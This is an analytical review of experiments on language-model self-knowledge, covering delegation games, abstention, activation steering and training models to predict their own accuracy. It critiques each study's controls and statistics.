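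### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's version for language models gives the model an invented teammate, whose accuracy Ackerman can set. The model first sees a record of 50 questions with its own answers and marks showing which ones the teammate got right. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers or delegates, aiming to maximize the team's number of right answers. Before the game, each model takes a baseline test on all the questions, which shows what it can answer without help.

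The 17 models date from early 2024 to August 2025 and include Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without reasoning, Grok 3 and DeepSeek Chat. They played with four question sets:

| Set | Content | Form | Surface features recorded for this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 447 hard science problems | multiple choice | field, human difficulty rating |
| GPSA | the GPQA problems | short answer | field, human difficulty rating |
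| SimpleQA | 500 factual questions | short answer | topic, type of answer |
| SimpleMC | the SimpleQA questions | multiple choice | topic, type of answer |

Ackerman also controls for each question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman adds a control for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. To calculate this estimate, Ackerman offers the model seven percentage ranges and averages their midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gives each range.

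This last control is the only one that could capture something like fame or general obscurity. But it may also remove some of the self-knowledge that the game is meant to detect, because a model that fails to recall a fact might infer that few people know it.

### Partial correlation

A model's choices can correlate with its correctness only because both depend on how hard the questions look. Partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that the controls can explain. The researcher predicts the choice from the surface features and subtracts the prediction, does the same for correctness, and correlates the two remainders. With a single control g, a choice d and correctness c, this comes to

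(r_dc − r_dg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_dg²)(1 − r_cg²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation.

In the earlier invented test, a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones right. Suppose it chooses to answer 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, and within each group its choice is unrelated to whether it knows the answer. The ordinary correlation between choice and correctness is still 0.37. Difficulty group correlates at 0.60 with choice and at 0.61 with correctness, and 0.60 × 0.61 is 0.37, so the partial correlation controlling for difficulty group is 0.

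Now suppose that in both groups the model answers 70% of the questions it would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong. The ordinary correlation hardly changes, at 0.39, but the partial correlation is 0.32. Within each group, whether the model answers predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, so a partial correlation of about 0.3 is a larger effect than it may sound.

### What the choices followed

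Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the choice to answer was 0.3. Many models had values significantly above zero on some sets, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

Partial correlation is symmetric, so a positive value also means that the choice predicts correctness beyond the listed features. This makes it the most relevant of Ackerman's results for self-knowledge, but the list of features is short, with no text encoder and no results from other models. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, also warns that unknown confounds could lower the estimate further.

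The measure can also understate how well a model distinguishes questions it would get right from those it would miss. Ackerman chose partial correlation partly because its maximum is 1, but the correlation between two yes-or-no variables can reach 1 only if both are yes equally often. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right and answers 90% of them. Even if it would have missed every question it delegates, the ordinary correlation is only 0.41. Some models in the game had a strong bias against delegating, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and Ackerman suggests this as a reason for GPT-5's weak result.

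Ackerman's second measure replaces correctness with entropy, the spread of the model's token probabilities over the answer options in the baseline test. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options share it equally. A model that uses an internal signal related to these probabilities should answer when entropy is low and delegate when it is high. Most of the models that return token probabilities showed this pattern on both multiple-choice sets, and the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best one. But in the baseline test, token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model could follow its token probabilities closely and still delegate many questions it would have got right.

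Surface cues often predicted whether models delegated at least as well as entropy or correctness did. Some of these cues were misleading, since nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy on the baseline test. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. An animal trained with rewards, such as a dolphin, would soon stop making this mistake. The models had probably learned from human writing which questions are supposed to be hard, and applied that to themselves.

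Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Variations on the game

Hampton describes another explanation, response competition, that needs no self-monitoring. If an animal sees the test and the option to decline at the same time, a strong urge to give one of the answers can keep it from declining. The Delegate Game has the same weakness. The model writes either an answer or the token for "delegate", so a very probable answer leaves little probability for that token.

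Hampton's remedy is to separate the two responses. Ackerman did this with several models that had done well, first asking only whether they wanted to answer, then showing them the question again if they did. With surface features controlled, the models' choices still generally followed baseline entropy, but less closely. Competition between tokens may explain the difference, although Ackerman notes that the awkward instructions could also have confused the models.

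Two more comparisons test whether simpler methods would work as well as a game with a teammate. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their replies usually followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did. In a version without a teammate, models could pass on a question or answer it and risk losing a point. Their estimates of how many educated people would know the answer predicted their choices to pass better than in the game with a teammate, by 0.07 AUROC. The teammate therefore seems to reduce the models' reliance on general difficulty, but doesn't eliminate it.

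Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model gets a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt describes that answer as wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it answered before and avoid it. Since any change in the prompt's wording can alter an answer, Ackerman subtracts the rate at which answers change under a neutral prompt, where the earlier response is described as lost in transmission.

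The best models changed their answers about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. Ackerman checked whether they were guessing at random, choosing implausible options or making their answers noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. The usual difficulty cues are little help in this game because they don't reveal which option the model chose. But many models may favor the same option, so testing whether the information is private would require another model to predict the tested model's first answer from the same prompt.

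### Abstaining from 1,000 questions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by a team at Google DeepMind, measures confidence before the model has any way to decline. The team turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones with four options and put 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled on another 1,000 questions to match actual accuracy. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. (The team left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time.)

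A logistic regression predicts GPT-4o's abstentions from its earlier confidence and three kinds of control. Difficulty is the share of 20 further runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher number means an easier question. The retrieval score measures how similar the question is to the Wikipedia text that a search for it returns. The ten embedding components summarize the output of a small text encoder, and the table lists the three largest.

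| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −5.26 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval score | −0.41 | 0.31 |
| Embedding component 6 | 0.106 | 0.026 |
| Embedding component 4 | −0.055 | 0.022 |
| Embedding component 2 | 0.054 | 0.021 |

A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowers the odds of abstaining by about 41%. The coefficients for difficulty and retrieval could easily be due to chance. Confidence also strongly predicted abstention in the other three models, with coefficients from −4.5 to −5.6 when difficulty was included in the regression.

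The DeepMind team says that, with all predictors on a common scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other. That fits difficulty and retrieval, but probably not the strongest embedding component. Predictors on the same scale have similar standard errors if they are not closely correlated, so dividing each coefficient by its standard error allows a rough comparison. This gives 10.6 for confidence and 4.0 for the component, which makes the effect of confidence closer to three times as large. Adding all the controls to a model that already included confidence also improved the fit significantly, so the question's text still influenced abstention.

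In a later phase, the team told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the earlier confidence and the threshold had similarly large effects on abstention, and the controls had much smaller effects. With the original wording, Gemma rarely abstained unless the threshold was high, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

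### What the controls miss

The difficulty score measures different things for different models. For GPT-4o, it is the model's own success rate, and the regression includes no other model's results. Controlling for it may therefore remove some of the effect of GPT-4o's self-knowledge along with the effect of difficulty shared across models. Paulewicz, Siedlecka and Koculak (2020) prove in *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* that controlling for performance on the task does not necessarily remove confounding, and can introduce bias, unless the researcher makes strong causal assumptions.

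For Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, the same score comes from only one outside model. The score's correlation with Gemma's own success rate over 20 runs was 0.44, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that rate.

The ten embedding components capture 23% of the variance in the encoder's 384 numbers. The method picks the components that vary most between questions, whether or not they relate to abstention, so the 23% doesn't measure how much of the relevant information they keep. A feature such as the obscurity of a name could be almost entirely in the part left out. No single component correlated above 0.17 with difficulty. A stronger control would train a classifier on all 384 numbers to predict abstention, as with the text-only baselines for probes.

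The retrieval score is weak too. The search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, and these all received a score of 0. For the rest, the score measured whether the question and the start of an article were about similar things, but the article might still lack the answer.

None of the text controls describe the answer options. One question in the set asks who won an engineering award in 2010, and one of its wrong options is "Golden Gate". Any reader can rule that out, so a question with several such options is easier than one with four plausible engineers. The researchers found that Gemma's hidden state contained almost no information about its later confidence until the model had processed the options. They take this as evidence that features of the question don't explain the confidence signal. But the options are also text, and their plausibility could be the surface feature that explains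 it.

### Steering the choice

A regression can't rule out every cue, but an experiment can keep the text fixed and change the model's internal state. The DeepMind team did this with Gemma, using activation steering. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could abstain. On 25 of them its best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the margin was small. The team then subtracted the average hidden state for the second group from the average for the first. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden state should make Gemma act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

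Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions without steering. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The questions were the same in both conditions, so cues in their text can't explain the difference.

The team then used mediation analysis to divide steering's effect on abstention among the routes by which it could occur. One route is the shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer on each question. Another is a change in policy, meaning that the model abstains more or less often at the same level of confidence. For each route, the analysis estimates how much steering changes that factor and how much the factor changes abstention, then multiplies the two estimates. The shift in probability accounted for 67% of the total effect, or 71% with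 a control for difficulty, and the change in policy accounted for 26%.

The 67% is less informative than it looks, because the shift in probability is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. Anything that made Gemma abstain more had to change the gap between those two probabilities. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the team built it from questions that differed in the same gap. It could represent confidence in the answer, readiness to answer, or how easy the question looks. A vector built from the first phase, before abstaining was possible, would separate confidence more clearly from the choice of whether to answer. The researchers instead built it in the setting where they would apply it, which is standard practice for steering.

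### Driving a choice without predicting correctness

The DeepMind study also asked each model to state its confidence in its earlier answer. The pseudo-R² in the next table measures how well a regression predicts abstention, from 0 for no help to 1 for perfect prediction. Every regression includes the controls.

| | Gemma | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, token confidence | 0.631 | 0.746 | 0.681 | 0.703 |
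| AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.604 |
| Pseudo-R², controls only | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| Pseudo-R², with token confidence | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Pseudo-R², with stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Pseudo-R², with both | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.233 | 0.155 |

In all four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token confidence did, but adding it to a regression that already included token confidence improved the prediction of abstention. For Gemma, stated confidence alone predicted abstention better than token confidence alone, although its AUROC for correctness was close to chance. Evidently, a signal can strongly influence what a model chooses while carrying little information about whether the model is right.

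The models' choices to answer or decline predicted correctness poorly. The next table compares each model's accuracy on the questions it answered with its estimated accuracy on the ones it declined. The estimate assumes that the model would have given as many right answers in total as it did when it could not abstain.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Share declined | Accuracy on answered questions | Implied accuracy on declined questions |
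|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

The accuracies on answered questions follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's printed figures of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen don't match those shares. On the same assumption, the choice to answer predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.57. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions and would have got about 60% of those right.

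The instructions may partly explain the gap between models' choices to answer and their correctness. They warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and recommended abstaining to be safe. Given that warning, a model could reasonably abstain on a question it would have answered correctly if forced to choose. But the gap also appeared under steering. Pushing Gemma from low to high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

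Hidden states also predicted Gemma's decisions to abstain much better than they predicted its correctness. A probe on the state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59, and the part of its signal not captured by the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Other information in the same state predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures and all the controls. They don't know what that information is. They conclude that internal confidence signals drive the decision to abstain, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is right.

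In the regressions, confidence predicts abstention beyond the measured cues, and steering the model's internal state changes its choice. Neither analysis tests whether confidence predicts correctness beyond those cues. Such a test would measure how much adding confidence to the same controls improves the AUROC for predicting correctness. The DeepMind team recorded every variable needed to calculate this for all four models.

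## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

A model's stated confidence is often nearly useless at first but predicts correctness much better after the model is trained on its own graded answers. The model may have learned to report something about its own state, such as whether it can retrieve the fact, or it may have learned from the grades that it tends to fail at history questions. Either would raise AUROC on new questions from the same source, and a text classifier can learn the second without any access to the model.

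### An early check for model-specific information

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Each model first answered every training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The researchers added an extra output for the prediction and trained the whole model along with it. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

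| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model did much worse on three of the four other tasks, so a good part of what it had learned applied only to trivia. It may have scored high on arithmetic simply because sums with long numbers look hard.

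Kadavath and colleagues recognised that the predictions might reflect only the difficulty of the questions. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and trained each to predict its own results on TriviaQA. Model A correctly answered 650 test questions that model B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong. A's average prediction was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right.

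The predictions are therefore specific to the model, but this doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose model A is better at sport and model B at films. Training on A's grades will raise A's predictions for sport, and the questions only A gets right will more often be about sport. A text classifier trained on the same grades would produce the same pattern.

A second experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers trained both models on both sets of grades, so that each also learned to predict the other's results:

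| Starting model | AUROC for A's results | AUROC for B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The two predictors for each target model learn from the same grades, so both can learn which topics that model fails. The starting model made no difference in predicting A's results, but starting from B was better than starting from A by 0.026 in predicting B's. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging.

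One way to read the table is that B is a slightly better predictor in general, and each model also has some advantage in predicting itself. If the two effects add, B's general advantage cancels A's self-advantage in the left column and combines with B's own self-advantage in the right column. Each effect is then about 0.013, which is small, and the estimate comes from a single pair of models.

### A record of past results

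*Generalized Correctness Models* makes the same comparison with newer models and draws a stronger conclusion, that reliable confidence comes from learning from a record of past results, not from introspection. The predictor is a language model whose input is the target model's name, the question and, in most tests, the target's full answer. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 graded answers per target model and tested it on about 3,500. The targets, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, answered exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA, and some also wrote database queries for the Spider dataset.

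A predictor that can read the answer benefits from knowing the subject, which is why Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results better than Llama did. The researchers therefore repeated the test without showing the answers. Llama's predictions of its own success on MMLU were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. The researchers take these similar scores as a sign that Llama has little private knowledge of its own correctness.

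However, Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "yes" would have done about as well. A tie at that level gives little evidence about private knowledge, because accuracy doesn't measure whether a predictor ranks the questions well.

An appendix to the paper gives AUROC for the same two models. Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732 at predicting Qwen's results, while Qwen scored 0.753 and Llama 0.747 at predicting Llama's. Qwen predicts both better, but its lead is 0.031 on its own results and only 0.006 on Llama's. The calculation used for models A and B gives Qwen a general advantage of about 0.019 and a self-advantage of about 0.013, the same size as in 2022. With 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so a self-advantage this small could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a real one.

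Even an exact tie would not show that a model has no self-knowledge. As with consensus confidence, the test is whether adding the model's self-prediction to the other model's prediction raises AUROC. A private signal can also be harder to detect when the models agree, which is why Ashuach and colleagues looked at subsets where they disagree. And a model that fails to use a signal after one round of training may still contain it. The paper's lay summary limits the finding to several settings, which is easier to defend than a general claim about introspection.

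The positive half of the conclusion rests on a predictor that the researchers trained on the results of eight models at once. It started from Qwen3-8B, as did the predictors that learned from a single target. All of them could read the answers to these MMLU questions:

| Target model | AUROC, trained on the target only | AUROC, trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
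| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Qwen3-8B predicts its own accuracy less well when trained only on its own record than when trained on the records of eight models. But the eight-model predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers, because the researchers matched its amount of training data to that of the eight single-target predictors combined. Some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

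It is also unclear how much the predictor uses any particular model's record. In a version that showed only the option the target had chosen, removing the target's name from the prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The drop should have been larger if the predictor relied heavily on differences between models, such as Llama being weak in one subject and Gemma in another. Its skill probably comes mostly from judging whether an answer is right, which would also explain why the skill carries over to models that were not in its training data. Someone who only needs a good error detector therefore has little reason to insist that a model judge itself.

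### Familiar topics and answer consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried to find out what the training teaches. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning first. This let them read two quantities directly from the probabilities a model gives to the options. Accuracy, in their terms, is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

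consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

A model that is confidently wrong has high consistency but low accuracy. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

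Yax and colleagues took about 10,000 training questions from MMLU-Pro and more than 100,000 each from MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and from generated arithmetic problems. They held out whole categories for testing. The medical test questions, for example, were all on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, which is much closer to the training problems. They then trained each model, with a linear probe on its final hidden state, to predict its accuracy before answering.

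Before training, stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73 on the held-out categories. Some of that difference may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number.

To see what the trained confidence followed, the researchers subtracted its correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that it follows accuracy more closely:

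| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | held-out topics from the same set | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | held-out arithmetic | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |

For example, across individual questions on the new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on many questions where the model firmly chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy, so the trained confidence identified most of the firm errors.

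The pattern on new topics is what we would expect if the predictor can't identify which of the model's consistent answers are wrong. If a model gives one option 97% probability on a set of questions, and that option is correct on 80% of them, the best single prediction for the whole set is about 0.78. Such predictions rise and fall with consistency even though the training target was accuracy.

Two further results support the distinction. First, the closer a test question was to the training questions, as measured by a text encoder, the more the trained confidence followed accuracy instead of consistency (a correlation of 0.49). Second, early in training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence followed consistency on both the training questions and questions from new topics. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the new topics.

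Yax and colleagues describe the consistency signal as first-person metacognition and the accuracy signal as third-person, since an outside observer could also learn from examples which questions a model fails. The third-person label seems right, but the first-person label needs another test, because the question's text may also predict consistency. Many models will choose the same option consistently when a question is easy, so a model's trained confidence might predict another model's consistency nearly as well as its own. Yax and colleagues don't make that comparison.

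The arithmetic result may also have other explanations. After training on 108,000 problems, the model may have learned which digits cause errors, or become better at arithmetic than the original model whose errors it predicts. A text classifier trained on the same problems would help separate these explanations from self-knowledge.

The probe may have read consistency off the output, because it sat where the model computes its option probabilities. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence on new topics still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared.

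### Rewarding answers and self-reports together

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) aimed to train self-knowledge while excluding the usual shortcuts. They asked the model each TriviaQA question twice, in separate conversations, once for the answer and once for whether it knows the answer. The model earns one point for a correct answer and one point if its yes or no matches whether the answer was correct.

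When the researchers removed the point for a correct answer and rewarded only the match between the model's self-report and its correctness, with the same training settings, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and to report that it didn't know the answer. Its self-reports were then perfect, but its accuracy was close to zero.

The training itself is an evolution strategy. At each step the researchers make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score every copy on both prompts, and move the original toward the changes that scored well. Confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of the probability of "yes" and "no" together. The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of Qwen2.5, including a comparison method that trains for calibration:

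| Parameters | Before | After calibration training | After joint training | Accuracy before and after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.751 | 43%, 42% |
| 3 billion | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.755 | 36%, 51% |
| 7 billion | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 50%, 61% |

All three model sizes end with an AUROC of about 0.75. Accuracy also rose by 10 points or more for the two larger models, so their AUROCs before and after training are based on different sets of errors. The before-and-after comparison is cleaner for the smallest model.

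A score of 0.75 on TriviaQA is not high for a trained predictor. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier, trained on tens of thousands of graded answers, scored 0.807 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same data set. The two studies prompted and graded the model differently, but the comparison suggests that Park and colleagues' models could have reached 0.75 by learning which trivia questions they tend to miss.

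Their controls address this only in part. The main measure, type-2 d′, compares how often a model says "yes" when it is right (the hit rate) and when it is wrong (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

d′ corrects for a general tendency to say "yes", but not for question difficulty. In the earlier invented test, a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones right. If it says "yes" to every easy question and "no" to every hard one, its hit rate is 75%, its false-alarm rate is 12.5%, and its d′ is 1.82. The best trained model in the study reached a d′ of 1.02 on TriviaQA.

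In another control, a single prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model's choice of whether to answer matched its correctness on 78% of questions, up from 60%. The skill therefore isn't tied to one prompt, but a model that has learned which topics it gets wrong could also apply that knowledge under a new prompt.

Park and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on three other sets of factual questions to check that they hadn't just learned rules about topics that hold only for TriviaQA. For the 3-billion-parameter model, d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on FreebaseQA, from 0.34 to 0.84 on NQ Open and from 0.19 to 0.60 on WebQuestions. This is decent evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on quirks of one data set. But all three sets contain short factual questions about many of the same subjects as TriviaQA, so a rule such as "I do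 well on actors" would probably transfer.

In the most promising control, the researchers trained the smallest model on half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events, and then applied their method using only TriviaQA. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity with the names from pretraining can't explain this increase.

However, the published figures suggest that this result rests on very few "yes" replies. The model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so saying "no" every time would have matched its correctness on 48.91% of them. Its actual match rate was 48.97%. With a d′ of 0.65, that is possible only if the model said "yes" to about one question in a thousand. If it had said "yes" to about half, the same d′ would have given a match rate of around 63%. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the experiment mainly shows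 that the model answered "no" for nearly all of the invented facts, including the half or so that it could recall.

### Equal labels and new topics

A model can learn its own weak topics from graded answers, so a text classifier used as the surface-feature baseline needs as many graded answers as the model had. If the model learned from 100,000 grades and the classifier from 1,000, part of the model's lead will come from information about topics that the classifier could not have learned. Both should also get the same kind of grade, because a success rate over thirty attempts per question, as in Kadavath and colleagues' study, is more informative than a single right-or-wrong grade.

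The baseline must also be able to learn from all the grades. A classifier with 19 handwritten features stops improving long before 100,000 examples, while a text encoder trained in full does not. A stricter baseline is a second language model of similar ability trained on the same grades, as in the experiments with crossed starting models.

The test questions should come from whole topics that appear in neither the model's training set nor the baseline's. If individual questions are held out instead, a predictor that has learned only that the model does better at science than at history will still rank new science and history questions well, though that rule would be useless for ophthalmology questions. The AUROC should also be calculated within each topic, since accuracy may differ between new topics as well.

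A baseline is still necessary on the new topics. Some surface features, such as how famous a name is or how plausible the wrong options are, predict correctness on almost every topic, and a model can learn to use them from any set of grades.

None of the four studies combines all of this. The comparisons between Qwen and Llama give both predictors equal data but don't hold out whole subjects. Yax and colleagues hold out whole topics but train no text classifier. A combined experiment might take 20,000 graded answers in 20 subjects, train the model and the baselines on all of them, and test on five other subjects. Repeating it with 200 and 2,000 answers would also be informative, because learning which topics have low accuracy takes many examples, whereas Yax and colleagues found that models pick up the consistency signal early.

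Their result also suggests that the baseline should include the model's token confidence from before it was trained to predict its accuracy. On new topics, trained confidence mostly followed how concentrated the option probabilities were, which a researcher can calculate without this training. If trained confidence improves on the text baseline but adds nothing once token confidence is included, the training has taught the model to report a signal that was already in its output.
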